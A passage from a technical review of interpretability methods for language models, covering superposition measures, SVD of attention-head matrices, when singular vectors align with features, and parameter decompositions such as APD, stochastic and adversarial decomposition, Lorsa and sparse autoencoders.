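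To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 neurons, and fitted autoencoders with 40 entries to their activations. The results correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the toy models' weights. This is good evidence that the measure can rank networks by their degree of superposition, but a correlation doesn't show whether the counts are right.

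The counts depend on the autoencoder's settings, especially the size of its list and the penalty that keeps most entries at zero. In small networks with 64 hidden neurons, $F$ levelled off as the list grew, as long as the penalty was at least 0.1. With a penalty of 0.01, $F$ kept rising because the autoencoder split single features into several, and with a penalty of 10, the autoencoder suppressed features altogether. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks measured with identical settings and not reading $F$ as a literal number of features.

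The paper's results for Pythia-70M support this advice. About 21,000 autoencoder features are active in one of its MLP layers, but the paper gives the effective number as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another. With 512 dimensions, that is about 11 or 20 effective features per dimension. Both figures are imprecise but indicate heavy superposition.

The measure can also miss superposition, because rarely active features contribute little to the entropy. Bereska and colleagues describe a network that uses 1,000 features but has an $F$ of only 50. If the layer had 100 neurons, $\psi$ would be 0.5, which they define as no superposition, even though the layer would have ten times as many features as neurons. A value well above one is therefore more informative than a value below one.

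### The subspaces that the SVD does recover

The SVD recovers subspaces more reliably than individual features. In the pentagon example, it can't identify any of the five feature directions, but it determines exactly which plane contains them. If that plane were part of a 768-dimensional residual stream, knowing it would rule out almost every direction the matrix might write in.

The SVD can also separate groups of features from one another. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along the perpendicular axis:

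$$W = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WW^\top = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac32 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac32 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 1.414 for the coin axis and 1.225, twice, for the plane of the hand game. The SVD therefore separates the two groups, but it can't find rock, paper or scissors within their plane. Shuffling the columns or rotating all the features together wouldn't change this. Because every feature has length one, the squared singular values for each group add up to its number of features, which is $2 \times 1.5 = 3$ in the plane and $1 \times 2 = 2$ on the axis.

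Ivanov and colleagues argue that a shared subspace can be meaningful in itself. Some features share dimensions only because they rarely occur together, but others share them because they are related. The days of the week, for example, may occupy one subspace because the model uses their cyclic order, which a list of seven separate directions would leave out.

How well this works depends on how the features are arranged. Ivanov and colleagues prove that, when the toy model has no capacity left, each feature ends up in a subspace whose directions all have the same singular value. The two overlapping features from earlier don't satisfy this condition, since each has 80% of its squared length along $u_1$ and 20% along $u_2$, and these directions have different singular values. If the hand game's triangle shared the space with a second triangle of the same size in a perpendicular plane, the condition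 would hold, but all four singular values would be equal. The SVD would then return one four-dimensional subspace and couldn't separate the two triangles.

A subspace can still help to test a feature that another method has proposed. If $u_1, \dots, u_r$ are the write directions of an attention head and $d$ is the unit direction of the proposed feature, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{r} (u_k \cdot d)^2$$

is the share of the feature's squared length that the head is able to write. For a random direction and a head with 64 components in GPT-2 small, the average share is $64/768$, or about 8%. A share of zero means that the head can't write along that direction at all. A share close to one means that it could, but showing that it does requires running the model.

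## When do an attention head's singular vectors line up with features?

The tracing methods described earlier treat each singular direction of a QK matrix as a candidate feature. This may be reasonable if the attention head responds to only a few features, because the singular vectors of its QK matrix could match those few no matter how many features the residual stream contains. By contrast, the SVD of a matrix that writes many overlapping features mostly returns mixtures of them, as the previous section explained.

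Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, study when this alignment happens. They try to explain why even one singular vector would match a feature, and why several would at once. The second is more surprising because singular vectors are perpendicular to each other, and features in superposition generally aren't.

### A toy model with an attention head

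They take the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues and add one attention head. Each token is a sum of features, $r = Wf$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The head compares a query token $r$ with several key tokens $s_j$, gives each the score $r^\top \Omega\, s_j$ with $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$, and applies a softmax. A table of numbers $T$ defines the score that the head should give:

$$\ell^{\text{target}}(r, s) = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, f_i^{(r)} f_j^{(s)} .$$

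$T_{ij}$ is how much the score should rise when feature $i$ is in the query and feature $j$ is in the key. Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's weights together to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty for attention that differs from the target.

In the simplest run, the model has 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head should respond only to feature $a$ in the query paired with feature $b$ in the key. After training, $\Omega$ has one large singular value. Its left singular vector lies along $a$ and its right singular vector along $b$.

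Informally, this alignment arises because the head needs $a^\top \Omega\, b$ to be large and $c^\top \Omega\, b$ to be small for every other feature $c$, so $\Omega b$ ends up along $a$. By the same reasoning, $\Omega^\top a$ ends up along $b$. Applying $\Omega$ and then $\Omega^\top$ to $b$ therefore gives a multiple of $b$, which makes $b$ a right singular vector.

### Theorem 1

To make this precise, let the unit vectors $x_i$ be the features that can appear in queries and $y_i$ those that can appear in keys, and collect them as the columns of $X$ and $Y$. The Gram matrices $\Sigma_X = XX^\top$ and $\Sigma_Y = YY^\top$ describe how the features are spread over the space. An ideal detector of the pair $(x_1, y_1)$ would give that pair a score of 1 and every other pair a score of 0. With more features than dimensions, usually no matrix does this exactly. The least-squares approximation satisfies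 $\Sigma_X\, \Omega\, \Sigma_Y = x_1 y_1^\top$, so up to a scale $\alpha$ it is

$$\Omega^\star = \alpha\, \big(\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1\big)\big(\Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1\big)^\top .$$

This matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors are proportional to $\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1$ and $\Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1$. Theorem 1 states that a head trained to imitate the attention of $\Omega^\star$ on random sums of features has $\Omega^\star$ as its only optimum. The proof has three steps:

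1. The training loss reaches its minimum only when the two heads' attention weights agree on essentially every input.
2. A softmax ignores a constant added to all its scores. Equal attention therefore means that $r^\top(\Omega - \Omega^\star)(s_j - s_1) = 0$ for every key $j$.
3. Random queries, and random differences between keys, cover every direction of the space. Only $\Omega = \Omega^\star$ satisfies the equation for all of them.

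The theorem proves less than its informal summary suggests. Franco and colleagues define the matrix to be imitated, $\Omega^\star$, as rank one with exactly these singular vectors, so the theorem proves only that training recovers that matrix. Their experiments use the ideal scores as targets, which $\Omega^\star$ only approximates. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the experiments, which are separate evidence.

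The inverse Gram matrix matters because a good direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. Take the two overlapping features from the previous section, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$:

$$\Sigma_X = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This vector is perpendicular to $x_2$, so a head that reads along it is unaffected by the second feature. Its cosine similarity with $x_1$ is only 0.8. Multiplying it by $\Sigma_X$ gives $x_1$.

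If the features are spread evenly, $\Sigma_X$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Its inverse then changes only the length of $x_1$, so the singular vector lies exactly along the feature. The pentagon is an example, with $\Sigma_X = 2.5\,I$. The SVD of the matrix that writes the pentagon can't find any of its five features, but a head that has learned $\Omega^\star$ for one of them has that feature as a singular vector, because training singled it out.

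### Perpendicular features

Without the head, the 20 features formed ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. Adding the head also made $a$ and $b$ perpendicular to every other feature and moved the remaining 18 into the other eight dimensions.

Franco and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction loss, and support this explanation with a second theorem. They fix $\Omega$ with one pair already aligned, let a second pair move, and add a penalty on the squared dot product between the two key features. If some perpendicular arrangement achieves the lowest possible attention loss, training must end in a perpendicular arrangement. The result depends mostly on that condition, and the penalty differs slightly from the one in the toy model, which doesn't penalize negative overlaps because the ReLU removes them.

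The attention loss probably matters more than this explanation implies. Reconstruction alone produced opposite pairs, so it can't have separated $a$ from its opposite. The head's scores don't pass through a ReLU, so if some feature $c$ pointed opposite to $a$, every query containing $c$ would get a lower score for keys containing $b$, which doesn't match the targets. Giving $a$ its own dimension removes that error.

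### Several pairs at once

A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect. The targets ran from 26 for the strongest pair down to 7, in steps of 1. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the targets.

In a smaller run with four pairs, the first left singular vector had turned to match the query feature of the strongest pair by about step 1,500 of 10,000, while that feature had hardly moved. The second left singular vector kept turning until about step 4,000, and then the second feature shifted abruptly, apparently towards a position perpendicular to the first feature. The other pairs followed, from strongest to weakest. Saxe and colleagues derived the same order for deep linear networks, although here the features move as well as the weights.

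In every one of these runs with several pairs, Franco and colleagues gave each pair in the target a different strength, which prevents ties between singular values. But a real head may well use several features about equally, and then the individual singular vectors could be close to arbitrary even if all the features were exactly perpendicular.

Alignment held across five random seeds, different context lengths, head dimensions from 4 to 10, and loss weights that varied a hundredfold. By default, each feature was active 52% of the time, so a typical token mixed about ten of the 20 features, which is much denser than the conditions that usually produce superposition. Alignment persisted when features were active as little as about 4% of the time. Below that, the relevant pairs occurred too rarely for the model to learn them. Language models train on far more data, so this threshold may not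 apply to them.

### Unevenly spread features

Real features aren't spread evenly, and the theory offers little help there. To measure the unevenness, write

$$\Sigma_X = \frac{N}{D}\,(I + E_X)$$

for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions, and take the largest eigenvalue of $E_X$ in absolute terms. It is zero for a perfectly even arrangement. A further theorem bounds the angle between singular vector and feature when this number is small. If both sides have unevenness $e$, the sine of the angle is less than $\tau/(1-\tau)$, where $\tau = 4e^2 + 4e$. The bound says something only when $e$ is below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues estimated the unevenness in GPT-2 small from the feature directions of published sparse autoencoders and got values between 10 and 55, depending on the layer.

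So they tested uneven features directly. They froze 20 features in 10 dimensions, stretched them all along one random direction to an unevenness of up to 50, and trained only the head. Even near the top of this range, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75. Multiplying the singular vectors by $\Sigma_X$, as in the example above, brought them much closer to the features.

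A similarity of 0.75 is not far above chance, since a random direction in 10 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.6 with the closest of ten perpendicular vectors. The test was also made easier because, before the stretching, the eight features of interest were perpendicular to each other and to all the rest. However, the severe stretching made it harder. At an unevenness of 50, one direction holds 85% of the features' total squared length, while in GPT-2 an unevenness of 55 corresponds to about 7%.

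The correction by $\Sigma_X$ could be useful in practice, but it requires knowing how the features are spread. In the setting of Theorem 1, the tokens' covariance matrix is proportional to $\Sigma_X$, so one could estimate $\Sigma_X$ from activations. But features in a language model occur at very different rates, so the estimate would give more weight to the common ones.

### Position and crowded heads

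Franco and colleagues also added rotary position embeddings to the toy model, with a context of 16 tokens. The targets for three feature pairs did not depend on position, and the target for a fourth varied with the distance between the two tokens. All four pairs aligned with singular vectors of $\Omega$, computed as if the distance were zero.

The model achieved this by placing different features in different dimensions. Rotary embeddings split the head's dimensions into pairs that rotate at different speeds. The model placed the position-independent features in the slow pairs, which rotate little over 16 positions, and the position-dependent pair of features in the dimensions whose speed matched its target. The slow pairs would rotate further in a longer context, so this result may not carry over fully to large models.

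The crowded case is more relevant to superposition. Franco and colleagues gave a head between five and ten feature pairs to detect. The head had five dimensions, and so at most five singular components. The strongest pairs each had their own component, while the weakest all shared the last one. The head couldn't distinguish these weak pairs and could match a query feature from one with a key feature from another. The same happened in a head with ten dimensions and up to 20 pairs.

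If this pattern holds in language models, a head's strongest components would be interpretable and its weakest would be mixtures of features. But the toy model never had more than twice as many pairs as dimensions. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions and might respond to several hundred features across all the text it processes, and nobody knows how those features would be arranged.

### Sparse attention in Pythia and GPT-2

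Franco and colleagues can't check for alignment directly in a language model, so they test a consequence. If each singular component responds to one feature pair, and the two tokens contain only a few relevant features, then a few components should account for the attention. They apply this to relative attention, which subtracts the average score of the other tokens, and measure how evenly its $n$ terms $c_k$ contribute:

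$$S = \frac{\big(\frac1n \sum_k |c_k|\big)^2}{\frac1n \sum_k c_k^2}.$$

$S$ is 1 if all the terms have the same size and $1/n$ if only one is non-zero. If four of 64 terms are equal and the rest are zero, $S$ is 1/16. In the toy model, $S$ fell during training when the tokens contained one relevant pair, fell somewhat less when they contained two, and stayed much higher when they contained none.

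They then examined Pythia-160M at about 130 checkpoints, using one IOI prompt and 12 heads that earlier research had linked to the task. The average $S$ fell during training, along a curve much like the toy model's. By the end, one to four components were typically enough to rebuild a head's relative attention. Some of the 12 heads showed little sparsity, possibly because they use many features.

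The small number of components is weak evidence by itself, because the count comes from applying Franco and Crovella's 2024 rule to relative attention, and that rule keeps few terms even when the terms are random. The fall in $S$ during training doesn't depend on that rule.

As a control, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated each head's left and right singular vectors and kept the singular values. The fall in $S$ disappeared. The sparsity therefore depends on the directions of the singular vectors. It doesn't come from a few large singular values, because the rotated matrices have the same ones.

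Most heads in GPT-2 small used only a few components across 128 IOI prompts with different names, objects and wording, and the number varied with the head's role. In the earlier study by Franco and Crovella, heads used one consistent set of components when attending to a token and a completely different consistent set when not attending to it. This makes it less likely that the same few components dominate regardless of what the head is doing.

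### Attention through small singular values

In several of Pythia's heads, the largest contributions came from components with some of the smallest singular values. This can happen when the two tokens have large projections onto those components' singular vectors.

The toy model seems to predict the opposite, since its most important pairs got the largest singular values. Theorem 1 suggests one way to reconcile the two. The singular value of $\Omega^\star$ is

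$$\sigma_1 = \alpha\,\lVert \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1\rVert\,\lVert \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1 \rVert ,$$

so it shrinks when a feature lies in a crowded direction. Suppose that $x_1$ lies along an eigenvector of $\Sigma_X$ whose eigenvalue is ten times that of the other directions. The singular value for $x_1$ is then a tenth of what it would be elsewhere. The features in the toy model were spread almost evenly, which would hide this effect. Franco and colleagues don't test this explanation, and features that are simply very strong in the activations would have the same effect.

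Truncating a QK matrix by singular value could therefore remove the components behind a particular attention decision. Staats and colleagues found that the smallest singular values of Pythia's query and key matrices mattered least for perplexity, but this doesn't rule out that possibility, because they measured average performance and decomposed all heads together.

### What sparse attention implies

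Sparse attention follows from alignment, but it can also arise without it. Suppose that a head responds to the overlapping features $x_1$ and $x_2$ through the matrix $\Omega = x_1 x_1^\top + x_2 x_2^\top$. Its singular values are 1.6 and 0.4, and its singular directions are the normalised sum and difference of the two features. If both tokens contain only $x_1$, the score is

$$x_1^\top \Omega\, x_1 = 1.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 1.28 + 0.08 .$$

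The first component accounts for 94% of the score, so the attention looks very sparse. Yet that component reads the sum of the two features, and it would also dominate if the tokens contained only $x_2$. A head that separated the two features perfectly would have $\Omega = \Sigma_X^{-1}$, and its score would split evenly between the components. Sparsity is therefore some evidence of alignment, but a component that mixes features can also produce a sparse score.

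Singular vectors could produce sparse attention by matching the main directions of a model's activations, which need not be features. The rotation control doesn't rule this out, because it uses random directions, which wouldn't be expected to match the main directions either. Staats and colleagues found that the singular directions with large singular values in Pythia's query and key matrices do line up with the main directions of the activations. Franco and colleagues raise a related possibility, that some singular vectors follow directions that many features partly share. They respond that singular directions are often interpretable, which would be surprising if most of them followed such shared directions. A stronger control would compare the singular vectors with other directions that account for much of the activations' variance.

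Franco and Crovella had earlier proposed a weaker relationship than one-to-one alignment. If the features a head uses are only nearly perpendicular, each feature may be a combination of a few singular vectors, and individual singular vectors needn't be meaningful on their own. Attention would still be sparse, and the head could recognise more subspaces than it has dimensions. The later ACC++ traces somewhat support one-to-one alignment, since Franco and colleagues found that most of the signals they traced used a single singular direction. But ACC++ can leave out real contributors, including the rest of a multi-dimensional feature.

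### Evidence from outside the group

A direct test needs features identified without the SVD of the weights. The method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) could supply them. The researchers choose a property, such as a word's category, and average the products $q k^\top$ of query and key vectors over cases where the property matches. They then subtract the average over cases where it doesn't and take the SVD of the difference. The number of large singular values gives the property's rank inside the head, and the singular vectors give its subspace.

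The method recovered the correct ranks on a toy task with two known variables as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When the head had too few, the variables went into superposition and the method failed. In Llama 3.1-8B, the categories fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each had rank one. When Lee and colleagues swapped the part of the keys in these five dimensions between two words, much of the attention moved from one word to the other, far more than when they swapped random five-dimensional subspaces.

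Other properties had higher rank. In heads that link an object to the box containing it, the object's position in the list usually had rank 2 or 3, and its identity had rank 9 or 10. A single singular vector can't match a feature of rank 9. Franco and colleagues allow for features that span several singular vectors, but that is a claim about subspaces and doesn't imply that each vector has its own meaning. The rank also depends on how one defines the property. In the toy task, the researchers had treated some variables as single units, but the heads split them into independent parts. Comparing these subspaces with the singular vectors of the same heads would test alignment in a language model much more directly than measuring sparsity does.

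In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against studying one head at a time. They trained a decomposition of a four-layer language model into rank-one pieces that can span several heads, and most of the query and key pieces in the second layer spanned more than one. One query piece and one key piece together made several heads attend to recent tokens. Deleting the query piece sharply reduced that attention in every head that had shown it strongly. The interaction between the two pieces was strong for nearby tokens and weak or negative for distant ones, so a QK matrix computed at distance zero would describe it poorly.

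Franco and Crovella had likewise reported surprising coordination across heads, and some singular vectors are nearly identical in several heads. Such sharing may be unavoidable. In the toy model, each feature the head used had its own dimension. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and if each used just three feature pairs of its own, there would be 864 features in a 768-dimensional stream. These couldn't all be perpendicular, so the heads must either share features or use some that overlap.

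## What do decompositions without the orthogonality requirement add?

The SVD returns perpendicular directions, and no more of them than the rank. Both limits disappear if one writes a matrix as

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top$$

with any number of terms and no condition on their directions. The price is uniqueness. Many sets of directions give the same $W$, just as different factors can produce the same attention head. Requiring the $u_c$ to be perpendicular to one another, and the $v_c$ too, leaves one answer, apart from signs and ties. Without that requirement, something else has to select among the splits.

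One option is to choose the split that needs the fewest terms on each input. In the pentagon example from earlier, a matrix writes five features in a plane. If most inputs activate one feature and each term is one column of the matrix, a typical input needs one term out of five. The SVD has only two terms, but most inputs need both. The choice depends on the data as well as the weights. If all five features were always active, every input would need all five columns, and the SVD would give the shorter description.

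### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned this idea into a training method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and write it as a sum of components $P_1, \dots, P_C$, each of which can include weights from every layer. Training minimises three losses:

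- Faithfulness is the mean squared difference between $\theta$ and the sum of the components.
- For minimality, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output on a given input. It adds up only the $k$ most influential components and penalises any difference between this partial network's output and the original's.
- Simplicity penalises active components for having high rank. The penalty is the sum of $\lambda^p$ over the singular values $\lambda$ of a component's matrices, with $p$ between 0 and 1. With $p = \tfrac12$, a single singular value of 2 costs 1.41, while two singular values of 1 cost 2.

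In the toy model of superposition, Braun and colleagues take the columns of $W$ to be the true mechanisms, since an input with only feature $i$ active needs only column $i$. APD recovered the columns' directions almost perfectly, but made the columns about 10% too short with five features in two dimensions and 6% too short with 40 features in ten. Braun and colleagues also trained a network to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, although some components partly computed a second one.

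APD is impractical beyond toy models. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the method finds the right decomposition only when its hyperparameters fall within a narrow range. One of these hyperparameters is $k$, the number of components an input should need, which nobody knows in advance for a language model.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by splitting each matrix separately into rank-one terms, which they call subcomponents. They also replaced the gradient estimates with a test of whether the network can do without a subcomponent. For each subcomponent, a small network predicts a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 on input $x$. The method then draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 and runs the model with

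$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c .$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can take any strength from zero to full. Training masks all matrices together and also one layer at a time, and penalises the resulting changes in the model's output. It also penalises high importance values and any gap between $W$ and the sum of the subcomponents.

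The random strengths reveal errors that a single deletion would miss. If two subcomponents contribute $+3$ and $-3$ to the same output, deleting both changes nothing, so a method that only deletes all the "unimportant" parts at once could mark both as unimportant. With independent random strengths, the average squared error is $9 \times \tfrac16 = 1.5$, so the method has to mark them as important.

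The table gives the results on the toy model. For each feature $j$, the cosine measures how closely the best-matching component's column aligns with the true column $W_j$, and the length ratio compares their lengths. The SVD figures are calculated. A singular component $\sigma u v^\top$ assigns feature $j$ the column $(u \cdot W_j)\,u$, so the cosine and length ratio both equal $|u \cdot W_j| / \lVert W_j \rVert$.

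| Method | Cosine, 5 features in 2 dimensions | Length ratio | Cosine, 40 features in 10 dimensions | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD (calculated) | 0.89–0.90 | 0.89–0.90 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Attribution-based | 0.998 | 0.893 | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| Stochastic | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

The SVD figures assume that the features form a regular pentagon in the smaller model and are spread randomly in the larger one. The smaller test is lenient, because in two dimensions the SVD scores close to 0.9 even though it doesn't recover the five features. The larger test separates the methods much more clearly.

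The "true" mechanisms here are the ones that satisfy the method's own criteria, so these scores show only that the training finds such parts, not that a language model consists of them.

Bushnaq and colleagues also placed an identity matrix in the middle of the toy model. APD failed on this version. The stochastic method still found one subcomponent per feature in $W$, and it split the identity matrix into as many subcomponents as the matrix has dimensions. Nearly every input requires all of these, so their individual directions are arbitrary even without the orthogonality requirement, just as they are in an SVD with equal singular values.

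The results still depend heavily on the settings, as the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons shows. APD split the network's MLP output matrix into about 100 components, one per function. The stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that act together as one rank-50 block. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which answer to expect, but they now believe APD's was wrong because $k$ was badly chosen. Their own method also split the matrix into roughly one subcomponent per function when they set the penalty on importance too high. The output error rose sharply in that case, which is a reason to prefer the 50 subcomponents, but the difference between good and bad settings may be less clear in a language model.

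### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Random masks rarely produce the most damaging combination of deletions. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the 2026 version from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses an optimiser to search for that combination. The optimiser adjusts the strengths of the unimportant subcomponents to change the output as much as possible, and training then reduces that change. Bushnaq and colleagues also keep the random masks and add a remainder term to each matrix so that the parts sum exactly to the original weights.

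They also penalise subcomponents that are important on many inputs. For example, two features can share one dimension, with $W = (1, -1)$. The terms $(1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$ each handle one feature, but their sum also has rank one, so a penalty that only counts active terms does little to favour splitting them. The new penalty grows slightly faster than the frequency of use. If each feature is active on 2% of inputs, a merged term is active on almost 4% and is penalised more than two separate terms at 2% each.

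Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to produce the decomposition described earlier. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 stayed in use, and a typical token position needed 205.

The next table gives the model's loss with only some subcomponents active and without the remainder terms. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

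| Subcomponents acting | Loss | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents together reproduce the model well, but using only the few that VPD selects for each token loses much of what the model learned late in training.

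VPD also remains vulnerable to the kind of search it trains against. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness but don't think it should be complete, because a long enough search can combine many small interference effects that never add up in normal use. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

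### What the subcomponents do

For the prompt "The princess lost her crown", Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that the model needs to predict "her". When the masks were trained without the adversarial search, six subcomponents were enough, and they raised the probability of "her" from 59% to 90%. The six formed two paths. One carried the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other detected the verb "lost" and promoted a pronoun. But when the optimiser set all the other subcomponents to their worst strengths, the probability fell below 0.05%. Masks trained with the search kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability then fell only to 44%.

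Bushnaq and colleagues expect most circuits found with learned masks to have this weakness. That includes the masks Ahmad and colleagues trained over singular components, since their training didn't search for harmful combinations. The collapse shows that the six subcomponents predict "her" only if nothing pushes towards other words, and the full model has to ensure that too. It doesn't prove that the model normally uses all the omitted parts, because the search may exploit interference.

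In attention, the method gives a more flexible description than the SVD. If $u^h_{Q,c}$ is the part of a query subcomponent that belongs to head $h$, then that head's QK matrix, leaving aside position, is

$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c,\,c'} v_{Q,c}\,\big(u_{Q,c}^h \cdot u_{K,c'}^h\big)\, v_{K,c'}^\top .$$

In this decomposition, any query subcomponent can interact with any key subcomponent, whereas the SVD pairs each query direction with exactly one key direction. In the second layer, one query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts strongly with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". These interactions help the model detect phrases like "it is" and "there are", but they also often make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

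Not every subcomponent has a single meaning. One on the path from "princess" to "her" responds to both female names and scientific text. When a language model had to pick the odd one out among a subcomponent's example inputs, VPD did about as well as transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate a layer with sparsely active units. VPD scored much worse before Bushnaq and colleagues filtered out importance values below 0.1. It had lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both were trained with the same objective.

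Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, changing what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. They chose this task because it looked easy. The edit worked, but a conventional low-rank fine-tune on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects.

### Did the extra terms matter?

VPD can use more components than a matrix's rank, but in this model it mostly used fewer. The 24 matrices have a rank of up to 768 each, so an SVD of all of them would give as many as 18,432 components. VPD kept fewer than 10,000 in use. In the second layer, every matrix had well under 768: 15 for the query matrix, 48 for the key matrix, 226 for the value matrix, 97 for the attention-output matrix and 462 for the two MLP matrices combined.

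This suggests that much of the benefit came from letting directions overlap and choosing them by their effect on the output. The model may still have superposition, because the subcomponents in use could outnumber the dimensions they span, and the loss figures show that they miss part of what the model does. The low count probably isn't due to having too few subcomponents available, since quadrupling the number available left the number in use about the same. Transcoders, by contrast, used more units when more were available.

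### Low-rank sparse attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, take a different approach. They train a new attention layer, called Lorsa, to imitate the output of an existing one. It has thousands of heads, and each head $h$ reads one direction $w_v^h$ from the tokens it attends to and writes one direction $w_o^h$:

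$$z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h\, (w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h .$$

At each position, only the $K$ heads with the largest $z_i^h$ contribute. For Pythia-160M, a layer with 12 ordinary heads becomes one with about 6,000, of which 64 are active. For Llama-3.1-8B, 32 heads become about 32,000, with 128 active.

The singular components of an ordinary head's OV matrix all share that head's attention pattern. Lorsa heads also share attention patterns, because in Pythia each group of 64 uses the same query and key weights. He et al. describe such a group as almost identical to an ordinary head, except that only some of its Lorsa heads are active at a time. But the SVD of a layer's 12 OV matrices gives at most 768 components, about an eighth of the number of Lorsa heads per layer, and uses all of them on every token.

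He and colleagues also wanted the attention pattern to depend on only one query direction and one key direction, but performance dropped when they reduced the number of query and key dimensions, especially below the number in the original head. They suggest that the computations behind attention may be multidimensional. This is some evidence against the idea that a single pair of singular vectors of the QK matrix explains each function of a head. Rotary position embeddings could partly explain the need for more dimensions, because they spread information about position over many dimensions.

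About a quarter of the Lorsa heads analyzed corresponded to several original heads. If "you" followed a word earlier in the text, one of these Lorsa heads repeats "you" when that word appears again. Two heads in the original layer contribute almost equally to this behavior, so an SVD of either one alone could find only part of it. Lorsa also found cleaner versions of known types of heads, including induction heads and heads that attend to the first token.

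In Llama, He and colleagues found a group of heads for arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more heads do the same for 62.

When a language model scored how easy the heads were to explain, Lorsa did better than sparse autoencoders in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3 and about the same in 15. However, Lorsa replaces the layer's weights rather than decomposing them. It has about eight times as many parameters as the original layer, so it could produce the same output in a different way.

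### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders approximate each activation vector as $h \approx \sum_k f_k d_k$, with more learned directions $d_k$ than dimensions and most of the $f_k$ at zero. They therefore describe the results of a computation rather than the weights that carry it out. The features also depend on the autoencoder's settings, as seen with the entropy measure of superposition. High scores on standard tests can be misleading too. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several such tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

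### Comparison with the SVD

| Method | Training cost | Uniqueness | Faithfulness to the weights | More terms than the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | None, and no data | Unique apart from signs and ties | Exact | No |
| Attribution-based | Very high: each component is as large as the network | Depends heavily on $k$ | Trained to sum to the weights | Yes |
| Stochastic | Lower, with rank-one parts | Depends on the importance penalty | Trained to sum to the weights | Yes |
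| Adversarial | Adds a search for harmful masks | Depends on the penalties, but the number of parts in use is stable | Exact with the remainder terms | Yes |
| Lorsa | 800 million tokens, with 8 times the layer's parameters | Depends on training and the number of heads | Imitates the layer's output | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | One extra network for each set of activations | Depends on its size and sparsity | Doesn't describe the weights | Yes |

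Training these decompositions takes far more compute than an SVD. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) compares several parameter decompositions, including VPD, on one matrix from each of three language models, and trains each decomposition on two billion tokens. For an MLP input matrix of GPT-2 small, it uses 24,576 components, 32 times the matrix's rank. An SVD of that matrix takes about a second on an ordinary computer.

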